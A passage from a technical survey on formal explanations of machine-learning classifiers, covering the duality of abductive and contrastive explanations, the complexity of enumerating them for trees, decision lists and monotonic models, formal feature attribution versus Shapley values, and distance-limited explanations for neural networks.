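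*On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) shows that even for a decision tree, an output-polynomial algorithm for listing the AXps would lead to one for dualization in general. The proof is for trees with yes-or-no features, and the reason is easy to see if one feature can take many values.

Suppose a bank offers three kinds of loan. A car loan requires document 1, a home loan requires documents 2 and 3, and a business loan requires documents 2 and 4. The decision tree first tests which loan the applicant has chosen and then checks the documents for that loan. An applicant who has chosen no loan and has no documents is refused. To change that decision, the applicant must choose a loan and provide all its documents, so the CXps are {loan, 1}, {loan, 2, 3} and {loan, 2, 4}.

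The AXps are {loan}, {1,2} and {1,3,4}. The last two are the minimal hitting sets of the three document lists. We could replace the document lists with any other collection of sets, and the tree would be about as large as the collection. A fast way to list the AXps of trees would therefore also be a fast way to list the minimal hitting sets of any collection.

Listing the absolute explanations of the whole model, also called prime implicants, is easier. De Colnet and Marquis gave an algorithm for trees, and for several more compact kinds of model, that finds each new one in time polynomial in the size of the model and the number found so far. The AXps of a decision are the absolute explanations that match the instance, so we could run this algorithm and keep only those. But there may be exponentially more absolute explanations than matches, so the algorithm could spend nearly all its time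 on explanations that do not match.

#### Is there a fast algorithm for dualization?

Nobody has found an output-polynomial algorithm for dualization or proved that none exists. An unconditional proof that none exists would show that P ≠ NP, because we can quickly check a proposed missing hitting set.

The strongest evidence against such an algorithm is *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa, October 2026). It turns 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula with at most three literals per clause, into the question of whether a list of hitting sets is complete.

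They divide the formula's variables into blocks. Each element of the new problem stands for one way of setting all the variables in a block. A hitting set must contain at least one element from each block and, for each clause, at least one element that makes it true. A satisfying assignment is then a minimal hitting set with exactly one element per block. There may also be minimal hitting sets with two elements from the same block. The researchers enlarge the sets to be hit so that all of these are small enough to list in advance. The resulting list is incomplete exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

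For a formula with $n$ variables, the construction has size $2^{O(n^{2/3}(\log n)^{1/3})}$. A polynomial-time completeness test would therefore solve 3SAT in about that much time, contradicting the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that 3SAT cannot be solved in time $2^{o(n)}$. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that dualization has no output-polynomial algorithm if ETH holds.

Fifteen days after the date on Kobayashi and colleagues' paper, *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (Science Official, 2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that its models had disproved ETH. If ETH is false, it cannot support their conclusion, but their construction does not depend on it. An algorithm could disprove ETH and still be much slower than $2^{O(n^{2/3}(\log n)^{1/3})}$. The case against fast dualization would then rest on the weaker assumption that no algorithm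 solves 3SAT within this bound. If one does, the construction would not show whether fast dualization is possible.

#### Shallow trees

This uncertainty does not matter for many trees used in practice. A CXp has at most as many features as there are tests on the path to its leaf. Huang and colleagues limited the trees in their experiments to depth six, so no CXp could have more than six features. Researchers have long known output-polynomial algorithms for dualizing collections of sets of bounded size. The AXps of shallow trees can therefore be listed in output-polynomial time, although the degree of the polynomial can grow with the depth.

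*Enumeration of minimal transversals of hypergraphs of bounded VC-dimension* (Mary, 2024) covers a wider class of collections. The VC-dimension of a collection is the size of the largest group of elements for which every subset of the group is the overlap between the group and some set in the collection. If no set has more than six elements, the VC-dimension is at most six. But a collection of large sets can also have a low VC-dimension, so some deep trees are easy cases too.

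### Monotonic classifiers

A classifier is monotonic if its classes have an order, such as grades from F to A, and increasing a feature never lowers the class. The loan rule is monotonic because meeting another condition never turns an approval into a refusal. In *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021) showed how to find one AXp or one CXp for such a model by running it twice per feature, without knowing how it works inside.

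Their example is a model that grades students. The score is 30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework, each marked out of 10. An optional project's mark replaces this score if the mark is higher. A score of 9 or more earns an A. A student with 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and no project scores 9.5.

To check whether a set of fixed features guarantees the A, we run the classifier on two inputs. One gives every free feature its lowest possible value, and the other gives every free feature its highest. If both inputs get the same grade, so does every input between them. Shrinking then works as follows:

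1. With the quiz free, the lowest score is 6.5, a C, so the quiz must stay fixed.
2. With the exam free, the lowest score is 3.5, an E, so the exam must stay fixed.
3. With homework free, the lowest score is 9, which is still an A, so homework can stay free.
4. With the project free as well, the lowest score is still 9, so the project can stay free too.

The AXp is {quiz, exam}, found with eight runs of the classifier.

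#### Why finding another AXp is hard

Finding one AXp for a monotonic classifier is easy, but Marques-Silva and colleagues proved that deciding whether a decision has more than $m/2$ AXps, where $m$ is the number of features, is NP-complete. The same holds for CXps.

The proof starts with any formula made of clauses, with $n$ variables. For each variable $a$, the classifier has a pair of yes-or-no features, "$a$ is true" and "$a$ is false", so there are $2n$ features in total. Nothing prevents an input from having both features of a pair. The classifier approves an input in either of two cases:

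- The input has both features of some pair.
- For every clause of the formula, the input has a feature that makes the clause true.

This classifier is monotonic, because adding features cannot undo either condition. The instance to explain has all $2n$ features, so the classifier approves it. Each of the $n$ pairs guarantees approval. No single feature guarantees it unless its literal appears in every clause, and formulas with such a literal are trivial to satisfy. The pairs are therefore $n$ AXps that we know from the start.

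Any other AXp has at most one feature from each pair, since otherwise it would contain a pair and not be minimal. It must guarantee approval even if all the other features are missing, so its features must make every clause true, which gives an assignment that satisfies the formula. Conversely, a satisfying assignment gives a set with one feature from each pair. This set guarantees approval, so it contains an AXp that is not one of the pairs. There are therefore more than $n$ AXps exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

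For example, take the clauses "$a$ or $b$" and "not $a$ or not $b$". Let features 1 and 2 stand for "$a$ is true" and "$a$ is false", and features 3 and 4 for the same statements about $b$. The AXps are {1,2}, {3,4}, {1,4} and {2,3}. The last two are the two ways to satisfy the formula. If we add the clauses "$a$ or not $b$" and "not $a$ or $b$", no assignment satisfies the formula, and only {1,2} and {3,4} remain. The classifier is then the original loan rule.

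An output-polynomial algorithm that lists only the AXps would therefore imply P = NP, because we could run it for the longest time it could need to list $n$ AXps, and if it had not finished by then, there would be more than $n$. This is a bigger obstacle than the one for trees, which have a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

#### Why completing both lists together is easier

This hardness result doesn't contradict a 1999 result by Vladimir Gurvich and Leonid Khachiyan, who showed that finding another explanation takes only quasi-polynomial time if we accept either kind. A list of AXps and a list of CXps are both complete exactly when the listed AXps are all the minimal hitting sets of the listed CXps. Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithms can test this without running the classifier. If the lists are incomplete, the test provides a set that hits every known CXp and contains no known AXp. This set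 is a seed in MARCO's sense, and we can use the classifier to shrink either the set to a new AXp or the features outside it to a new CXp.

There is no conflict, because we cannot choose whether the next explanation is an AXp or a CXp, and the running time depends on the length of both lists. If the formula in the proof is unsatisfiable, the classifier is the loan rule with $n$ routes, so there are $n$ AXps and $2^n$ CXps. Even if we find all the AXps early, we cannot use the test to confirm that there are no more until we have found all the CXps. Each CXp shows that one assignment fails to satisfy the formula, so completing the list of CXps amounts to checking every assignment.

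#### Results on monotonic models

Marques-Silva and colleagues combined MARCO with their fast method for shrinking explanations. They tested the combination on a neural network that predicts the fuel economy of cars and on a tree ensemble for diabetes data.

| | Neural network | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 100 | 69 |
| Explanations of both kinds, on average | 2.35 | 9.09 |
| Seconds, on average | 105.9 | 16.4 |
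| Share of time spent running the classifier | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

The SAT solver that finds the seeds took almost no time, because there were so few explanations.

They also compared their method with Anchor, a popular tool that looks for sufficient conditions by sampling inputs. On a decision tree for bankruptcy risk, 64.1% of Anchor's explanations did not guarantee the prediction, compared with 18.8% on the diabetes model. They note that having every AXp let them be certain about these errors. For a monotonic model, however, running the classifier on the lowest and highest inputs is enough to check a proposed explanation, so this comparison did not require the full list.

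### Decision lists

A decision list, such as the dolphin rules, is a sequence of rules in which the first rule whose conditions hold gives the answer, with a default answer at the end. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even one AXp for decision lists unless P = NP, although they look at least as simple as trees.

Any formula made of clauses can be turned into a decision list with one rule per clause, which answers "no" if every literal in the clause is false, and a default answer of "yes". The list then answers "yes" exactly for the assignments that satisfy the formula. For an input with the answer "no", the only AXp is the empty set if the formula is unsatisfiable, because the answer is then always "no". Otherwise, every AXp contains at least one feature. Finding any AXp for that input therefore determines whether the formula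 is satisfiable.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva translate a decision list into clauses for a SAT solver. To require a different class, they state that no rule with the current class gives the answer. For each such rule, either one of its conditions fails or an earlier rule applies. For the animal with no gills, few teeth and length 5, which the default rule classifies as a dolphin, the hard constraints are as follows:

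- The rule for many teeth does not give the answer, so the animal has few teeth or has gills.
- The default rule does not give the answer, so the animal has gills, many teeth or length 4.

The animal's feature values are the relaxable constraints. If we keep "no gills" and "length 5", one hard constraint requires few teeth and the other requires many. These two values therefore form a MUS, which gives the AXp {gills, length}.

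#### Every explanation for 360 lists

The researchers trained 360 decision lists, using five different training sets for each of 72 datasets. They used the CN2 learning algorithm and left out newer ones because those produce lists too short to be interesting. The CN2 lists had between 6 and 2,055 rules, and the largest formula had 3.9 million clauses. For each list, they tried to find every explanation for every instance in the dataset within 30 minutes, and all 360 runs finished.

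| | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|
| Number per dataset | 16 to 72,838 | 23 to 248,825 |
| Average number per instance | 1 to 22.7 | 1 to 20.8 |
| Average number of features | 1 to 15.8 | at most 2.8 |

Most instances had only one AXp but many CXps.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva also compared three ways to run the search. Two were versions of MARCO that find both lists. One has to shrink only the CXps, like the 2020 algorithm for boosted trees, and the other swaps the roles of AXps and CXps. The version that shrinks CXps was faster, as we would expect, since a MUS is usually harder to extract than an MCS.

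The third method lists only the CXps and blocks each one it finds. It was the fastest on most datasets, but on some it was slower than the MARCO versions, possibly because of the large number of blocking clauses. Listing both the AXps and the CXps can therefore take less time than listing the CXps alone.

The proof of hardness concerns the worst possible decision list, so these results do not contradict it. A list learned from data may not resemble one built to encode a difficult formula. But the experiments cannot guarantee that the next list will be easy, whereas the analysis of decision trees gives that guarantee for trees.

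### Small models and small explanations

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes finding a single explanation hard. It covers models with yes-or-no features, including ensembles that take a majority vote. In the table, "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

| Model | Any AXp | Minimum-size AXp | Any CXp | Minimum-size CXp |
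|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision tree | polynomial | hard | polynomial | polynomial |
| One decision list | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Majority vote of trees | hard | hard | hard | hard |

The duality explains the first row. We can list all the CXps of a tree and pick the smallest. But a minimum-size AXp is a minimum-size hitting set of that list, and finding one is NP-hard.

The researchers then asked whether the hard cases become easier when some part of the model is small. For decision lists, the problem stays hard even if no rule has more than a fixed number of conditions. It becomes easier when the list has few rules, because the running time may grow exponentially with the number of rules but only polynomially with the rest of the input.

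Keeping each tree small does not make a majority vote of trees easy to explain if there can be any number of them. With a fixed number of trees, finding an AXp or a CXp takes polynomial time, but the degree of the polynomial probably has to grow with the number of trees. If the trees are both few and small, even minimum-size explanations can be found efficiently, in the same sense as for lists with few rules.

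Small CXps are easier to find than small AXps, whatever the model. When features are binary, changing the class with a minimum-size CXp means reversing all its features, so we can search for one by reversing the features in each set of up to $k$ and running the classifier. With 30 features, finding a smallest CXp of up to three features takes at most 4,525 trials. This does not work for AXps, because a single run cannot show that fixing some features guarantees the class. For decision lists, finding a minimum-size AXp is hard even when it has a fixed number of features.

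## From the full list to feature scores, 2023 to 2026

On average, a decision by the German credit model has more than a hundred explanations. A list that long may be of no use to the person who asked, even if it is correct and complete. A single AXp is easier to read, but choosing one is arbitrary when dozens are equally valid. The usual reply is that a program can summarise the full list.

### Counting abductive explanations

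Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, give each feature a score equal to the share of AXps that contain it. They call this formal feature attribution (FFA). If $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of all AXps of a decision, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{ffa}(i) = \frac{|\{\mathcal{X} \in \mathbb{A} : i \in \mathcal{X}\}|}{|\mathbb{A}|}.$$

Suppose a bank approves applicants who have a steady income (feature 1) and either low debt (feature 2) or a guarantor (feature 3). For an applicant with all three, the AXps are {1,2} and {1,3}. Income is in both, so it scores 1, while low debt and the guarantor score 1/2 each.

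A feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant and 1 exactly when it is necessary, meaning it forms a CXp by itself. The scores add up to the average size of an AXp, which is 2 here, so they are not shares of a whole.

FFA ignores how large each AXp is. A feature that guarantees the decision together with one other feature arguably matters more than a feature that needs nine others. Yu and colleagues therefore also define a weighted version, in which each AXp has one point to divide equally among its features:

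$$\mathrm{wffa}(i) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{A}|} \sum_{\mathcal{X} \in \mathbb{A},\ i \in \mathcal{X}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

These scores always add up to 1. For the loan they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In the experiments, the two versions were almost identical after rescaling.

Their first example is a model of three small trees that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. For one person, the AXps are {education, working hours} and {education, marital status}, so education scores 1 and the other two features score 1/2. LIME and SHAP both gave some weight to the person's family relationship, which is irrelevant to this prediction, and neither ranked education first.

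### Why a complete list of CXps is not enough

A feature's score is above zero exactly when the feature is relevant. For a decision tree, we can check this quickly from the CXps. But Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) argued in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* that computing the FFA score itself from the complete list of CXps is #P-hard, even if every CXp has only two features.

#P is the class of problems that ask for the number of solutions, where a proposed solution is quick to check. A polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-hard problem could also count the satisfying assignments of any logical formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one.

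If every CXp has two features, we can draw the CXps as a graph, with a point for each feature and a line between any two features that form a CXp. A set of features that contains at least one end of every line is called a vertex cover, and the AXps are the minimal vertex covers. In the original loan example, the CXps {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3} and {2,4} form a square, and the AXps {1,2} and {3,4} are its two pairs of opposite corners. Any graph can arise in this way. We can use a classifier that approves applicants who have at least one of the two features on every line, and explain its approval of an applicant who has every feature.

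Counting the minimal vertex covers of a graph is #P-complete, which is implicit in a 1983 paper by Provan and Ball. Suppose we want to find this number, $N$, for some graph. Add a new feature $s$ and connect it to every feature already there. The minimal vertex covers of the larger graph are of two kinds:

- If a cover contains $s$, its other features must form a minimal vertex cover of the original graph. Each of the $N$ possibilities works, because a minimal vertex cover always leaves out at least one feature, and then $s$ is needed for the line to that feature.
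- If a cover does not contain $s$, it must contain every other feature. There is exactly one such cover.

The score of $s$ is therefore

$$p = \frac{N}{N+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A fast way to compute one score would thus be a fast way to count minimal vertex covers. $\blacksquare$

For example, the CXps {1,2} and {2,3} have two minimal vertex covers, {2} and {1,3}. If we add feature 4 and the CXps {1,4}, {2,4} and {3,4}, the AXps are {2,4}, {1,3,4} and {1,2,3}. Feature 4 scores 2/3 because it is in two of the three AXps. Dividing 2/3 by the remaining 1/3 gives 2, the number of minimal vertex covers we started with.

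The proof in the 2023 paper uses a different construction and contains a mistake. The construction takes two copies of the graph and connects one feature in the first copy to every feature in the second. The proof then assumes that a minimal cover of the combined graph is also minimal within the first copy, but the chosen feature may be needed only to cover its lines to the second copy. For the CXps {1,2} and {2,3}, with feature 1 chosen, the paper's formula gives four covers instead of two. The theorem is still true, as the simpler construction shows.

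Exact scores are hard to compute for decision trees too, even though relevance is easy. In the earlier bank example, the tree first tests which kind of loan the applicant has chosen and then checks the documents for that loan. The documents can be the vertices of a graph, with one kind of loan for each edge, requiring the two documents at its ends. If an applicant has chosen no loan and has no documents, the AXps of the refusal are {loan} and the $N$ minimal vertex covers. The choice of loan therefore scores $1/(N+1)$, so $N$ can again be computed from the score.

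Both constructions need a very precise score. If $N$ is a million, the score of $s$ is about 0.999999, and knowing only that it is close to 1 barely narrows down $N$. The proof therefore does not rule out fast methods for estimating scores.

### Varied explanations early or a complete list sooner

MARCO outputs explanations as it runs, so we can compute scores from the AXps found so far and update them as more arrive. In their first paper, Yu and colleagues found that aiming at CXps gave better estimates early on than aiming at AXps, even though only AXps count towards the scores.

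Enumeration that targets AXps uses minimal seeds (small sets of fixed features), which tend to produce CXps first. The AXps that appear early tend to resemble one another, because the solver builds on its previous work to find each hitting set.

To target CXps, the search uses maximal seeds, which tend to produce AXps first. Each seed leaves out at least one feature from every known AXp, which pushes the search towards features it has not used yet.

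The bank with 20 separate routes to approval shows how well this can work. For an applicant who meets all 40 conditions, the first 20 rounds find all 20 AXps. Each feature is in exactly one of them, so the scores are already correct, at 1/20 each. MARCO must still find about a million CXps to confirm that the list is complete.

Aiming at AXps usually completes the list sooner because the rounds tend to be shorter, though their number is the same either way. MARCO then has to shrink only CXps. These tend to be small, so most oracle calls find an input with a different class, and the solver can stop as soon as it finds one. When MARCO aims at CXps, it has to shrink only AXps, and each feature it removes requires a proof that no such input exists.

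#### Switching without restarting the solver

The second paper combines the two approaches. The algorithm starts by aiming at CXps and keeps track of the 50 most recent explanations of each kind. It switches to AXps when either of these conditions holds:

- The recent AXps are on average at least twice as large as the recent CXps. Shrinking CXps is then likely to be the cheaper task.
- The size of the newest CXp is within one feature of the recent average. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the AXps found so far are varied enough.

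Switching from maximal to minimal seeds is simple because MARCO's map has the same clauses in both phases. The algorithm only has to change the solver's default guess for each feature from "fixed" to "free", and the solver keeps all the explanations and everything it has learned from them. The researchers' implementation switches only once, because the search for AXps normally finishes first and there is no reason to switch back.

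They tested it on boosted trees with 25 to 40 trees per class, using 15 instances from each of five datasets. Two datasets had handwritten digits (1 or 3, and 1 or 7), one had chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, and two had short texts (headlines that might be sarcastic, and tweets that might report a disaster). They reduced the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 10 by 10 because exact scores for the originals were too hard to compute. The table gives the time to reach exact scores for the 75 instances.

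| | Aiming at AXps | Aiming at CXps | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean seconds | 3,255 | 19,312 | 3,510 |
| Shortest | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Longest | 29,191 | 55,952 | 30,882 |

On average, switching took about four minutes longer than aiming at AXps throughout, and over four hours less than aiming at CXps throughout. Its advantage over aiming at AXps throughout is a better estimate at the start. To average over instances of different difficulty, the researchers measured time as a fraction of the slowest method's run. Aiming at CXps gave smaller errors only for the first 4% of that time, which is about 13 minutes of an average run, and ranked the features better only for the first 1%. Switching therefore helps mainly users who may have to stop early. Those who know they can wait for the exact scores may as well aim at AXps from the beginning.

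Some models don't require this compromise. In the first paper, Yu and colleagues explained logistic regression models that predict whether a change to a program will introduce a bug. These models are monotonic, so shrinking is fast, and computing exact scores took less than a second per instance.

### The dispute with Shapley values

FFA competes with a much more popular way of scoring features. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff fairly among the players of a game. A function $v$ gives the value of each set of players. The players join one at a time in a random order, and a player's Shapley value is the average change in $v$ when that player joins. With $m$ players in a set $\mathcal{F}$, this is

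$$\mathrm{Sv}(i) = \sum_{\mathcal{S} \subseteq \mathcal{F} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|\mathcal{S}|!\,(m-|\mathcal{S}|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(\mathcal{S} \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathcal{S})\big].$$

In SHAP, the players are the features, and $v(\mathcal{S})$ is the model's average output when the features in $\mathcal{S}$ keep their values and the others vary.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that Shapley values mislead even when computed exactly. Their example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. We can read it as an alarm that sounds if it is armed and exactly one of its three sensors trips. In the case to be explained, the alarm is armed but silent because no sensor has tripped. The only AXp consists of the three quiet sensors, since they guarantee silence whether or not the alarm is armed. Each sensor is also a CXp, because tripping it alone would set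 off the alarm. The arming switch is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 0.17, larger in magnitude than each sensor's −0.12.

The alarm sounds for three of the 16 possible inputs, and for three of the eight in which it is armed. Being armed therefore makes an alarm more likely, and the Shapley value of 0.17 measures that. Its sign is also correctly the opposite of the sensors', which make an alarm less likely. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that the sign does not help, because the arming switch has no role in either keeping the alarm silent or setting it off.

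They checked how common such cases are by computing Shapley values for every input to all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, a total of 1,048,544 instances.

| Case | Share of instances | Share of functions with at least one such instance |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute value than a relevant one | 10.0% | 61.7% |
| The same, and both values have the same sign | 1.1% | 11.6% |
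| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 4.1% | 11.9% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute value | 0.2% | 1.9% |

The paper emphasises the percentages of functions, which are much higher because a function counts if even one of its 16 instances is bad. For a person who receives one explanation, the share of instances is more informative. Most functions of four features are also very different from a trained model, so Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) tested two published decision trees in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to a tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 82 of the 486 possible inputs to a textbook tree for judging whether a fruit is ripe.

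#### Two meanings of importance

Huang and Marques-Silva reject the objection that Shapley values and AXps measure different things and so can disagree without either being wrong. They cannot see what a score could mean if it is zero for a feature that decides the prediction and large for a feature that plays no part in it. They also point to a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of zero.

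The disagreement is largely about the word "influence". That promise rests on the mathematical property that a player scores zero if adding it to a set never changes the set's value. The arming switch does change the average output, so its nonzero score does not violate the property. But the critics are right that someone who reads "no influence on the prediction" in the ordinary sense would wrongly expect the switch to score zero.

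Averages also have the advantage over guarantees that they can give little weight to unlikely inputs, provided those likelihoods are estimated well. A single input with a different class breaks a guarantee, even if that combination of values never occurs in practice. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this can make AXps longer than necessary.

Critics of Shapley values have also answered two technical objections. One is that SHAP could compare the instance with a fixed baseline input instead of averaging over many. Huang and Marques-Silva report finding even more problems in their first experiments with baselines. The other is that the critics' examples use models whose outputs jump. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe a continuous model with two features in which the only relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero.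 They conclude that researchers should reassess the main findings of the many publications that rely on SHAP. The examples are a good reason to check these findings, but they do not show how many would change.

### Several scores for one patient

Independently of the work on FFA, Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) studied three ways to combine AXps into feature scores. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* identifies the properties that uniquely determine each score. Two of the scores come from the theory of voting power and match FFA and its weighted version up to scaling. The third, responsibility, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest AXp that contains the feature.

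The choice can matter a lot. For one patient, the meningitis tree has four AXps: {petechiae}, {age, neck stiffness}, {age, vomiting} and {age, zone, seizures, headache}. Petechiae are small spots under the skin, and "zone" is whether the patient lives in a city, on its outskirts or in the country. The duality gives four CXps: {petechiae, age}, and three that each consist of petechiae, neck stiffness, vomiting and one of zone, seizures and headache. The table also gives the share of CXps that contain each feature, and the SHAP-style Shapley values from Huang and Marques-Silva.

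| Feature | FFA | Weighted FFA | Responsibility | Share of CXps | Shapley value, average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petechiae | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.137 |
| Age | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.117 |
| Neck stiffness | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.012 |
| Vomiting | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.012 |
| Zone | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Seizures | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
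| Headache | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Coma, sex | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | under 0.001 |

Petechiae alone guarantee the prediction, but FFA gives them the same score as headache, which needs three other features to do so. Age comes first because it is in three of the four AXps, although it guarantees nothing by itself. Counting CXps instead puts petechiae first and ties age with headache. The two lists contain the same information, since each determines the other, but counting them gives very different rankings. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), which applies FFA to simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols, calls FFA an "unbiased" measure of influence, but this patient's scores suggest otherwise.

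The Shapley values are also flawed here, because they assign zero to the zone, which is a relevant feature. But they rank petechiae first, and the relevant features they rank last are the ones that matter only in a group of four.

#### Keeping the formula and changing the game

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the average output with a test of whether the fixed features guarantee the prediction. In their game, $v(\mathcal{S})$ is 1 if $\mathcal{S}$ is a weak AXp and 0 otherwise. If we fix the features one at a time in a random order, a feature's score is the probability that fixing it turns the set of fixed features into a weak AXp.

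With this change, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. If adding a feature completes the guarantee, the resulting set contains an AXp, and that AXp must include the feature, because otherwise the guarantee would already have been complete. Conversely, a feature in some AXp completes the guarantee in any order that starts with the other members of that AXp and then adds the feature. For the silent alarm, the arming switch scores 0 and each sensor scores 1/3. For the bank that requires an income and either low debt or a guarantor, the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. For the patient, petechiae score 0.57, age 0.26, neck stiffness and vomiting 0.07 each, and the other three relevant features 0.007 each.

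These scores are also the same whether the game uses weak AXps or weak CXps. In the game with weak CXps, a feature scores when freeing it makes another class possible for the first time. A set is a weak CXp exactly when its complement is not a weak AXp, so the feature that completes a guarantee in one order also first makes a change possible in the reverse order. Every order has a reverse, so the two games give the same scores.

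No known polynomial-time algorithm computes the new scores exactly. The researchers' tool, nuSHAP, estimates them without a list of explanations. It samples random orders and tests at each step whether the fixed features are a weak AXp. For complex models, it tests the guarantee only on a sample of data, which is a weaker condition.

In tests on 11 datasets, Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features according to nuSHAP and SHAP, rating their similarity from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical rankings). The average similarity was 0 for handwritten digits and at most about 0.2 for several other datasets, but 0.70 and 0.84 for the two decision trees, so their report of "essentially no correlation" is too strong. Both tools also estimated their scores, so some of the disagreement may come from estimation errors rather than the change of game.

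### What an incomplete list can support

A search for AXps that stops early still puts limits on the FFA scores. Every feature in a known AXp has a score above 0, and every feature missing from a known AXp has a score below 1. Every AXp also contains at least one feature from each CXp, so the scores of the features in any CXp add up to at least 1. A feature that is a CXp by itself therefore has a score of exactly 1, even if some AXps have not been found. In the example with income, debt and a guarantor, the CXp {2,3} shows that low debt and the guarantor cannot both have scores below 1/2.

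Responsibility is also easy to bound from below. If a known AXp has three features, each of them has a responsibility of at least 1/3, and finding more AXps can raise this bound but never lower it.

An incomplete list cannot show that a feature is irrelevant. After finding only {1,2}, we would estimate the scores of features 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 1 and 0, when the correct ones are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The known AXps are also not a random sample, because the solver determines which ones come first, so we cannot attach a margin of error to the scores. We can do so with nuSHAP, because it samples the orders at random.

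In their first paper, Yu and colleagues measured how close early FFA estimates came to the exact scores on the 10-by-10 images. The error in this table is the sum of the absolute differences over all 100 pixels.

| Task | LIME | SHAP | FFA after 10 seconds | FFA after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 or 3 | 11.50 | 10.07 | 5.74 | 2.67 |
| Digits 1 or 7 | 12.64 | 8.28 | 4.16 | 1.01 |
| Pneumonia or normal | 17.32 | 17.90 | 5.37 | 1.64 |

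LIME and SHAP give different scores from FFA, but this is not an error because neither is designed to estimate it. The last two columns are more useful, showing that the estimates of FFA improved steadily but still had visible errors after 20 minutes. The pixel ranking also settled slowly. For telling 1s from 3s, its rank correlation with the exact scores was 0.49 after ten seconds, barely above SHAP's 0.48, and 0.80 after 20 minutes.

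Yu and colleagues had no exact scores for the full 28-by-28 images, so they compared earlier estimates with those obtained after two hours. The earlier estimates moved steadily closer to the two-hour ones, but the list of AXps at two hours was incomplete and may have missed whole groups. They leave open whether early estimates generally approach the exact scores quickly.

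## Neural networks and robustness checkers, 2021 to 2026

The duality holds for neural networks as for any other classifier, but an algorithm can use it only if an oracle can decide whether fixing a set of features guarantees the class. Even a small image classifier can have hundreds of units, but exact methods can handle only a few tens, according to *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023).

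### Why exact solvers stalled

Most of the networks in this research are made of ReLU units. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). If we knew which units were on and which were off, the rest of the calculation would be linear and easy to check. But 20 units have about a million on-off patterns, and 300 have about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

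Solvers avoid some of this work by computing the range of each unit's sum in advance. A unit whose sum cannot be negative is always on, and one whose sum cannot be positive is always off. This helps little when the free features can take any value, because most ranges then include both signs. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, trained small networks to classify MNIST digits. With every pixel free, the ranges did not fix any unit as always on or always off.

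### Explanations within a distance

Huang and Marques-Silva made the question easier by considering only inputs close to the instance. They choose a distance $\epsilon$. Let $B_\epsilon$ be the set of all points within that distance of the instance. A set $\mathcal{X}$ is a weak AXp within $\epsilon$ if

$$\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c \ \text{ for every } \mathbf{x} \in B_\epsilon \text{ that has } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in \mathcal{X}.$$

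A set $\mathcal{Y}$ is a weak CXp within $\epsilon$ if

$$\kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c \ \text{ for some } \mathbf{x} \in B_\epsilon \text{ that has } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \notin \mathcal{Y}.$$

As before, the AXps and CXps are the subset-minimal ones. The distance can be the sum of the changes to all features ($l_1$), the straight-line distance ($l_2$), the largest change to any one feature ($l_\infty$) or the number of features that change ($l_0$).

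The duality still holds because its proof relies only on both properties being upward closed and on a set being a weak CXp exactly when its complement is not a weak AXp. Both facts remain true if we replace "every point" with "every point within $\epsilon$". When the problem is written as a contradictory formula, the distance limit is one more hard constraint. If no point within $\epsilon$ has a different class, there are no CXps and the only AXp is the empty set, as with the bank that approves everybody.

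In Huang and Marques-Silva's example, the three features can take any real values. The class is 1 if $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$, and 0 otherwise. The instance (1,1,1) has class 1. Without a distance limit, changing any one feature can flip the class. For example, raising $x_2$ to 4 makes $x_2 + x_3$ equal 5, while $4x_1$ is 4. Each feature is therefore a CXp by itself, and the only AXp is {1,2,3}.

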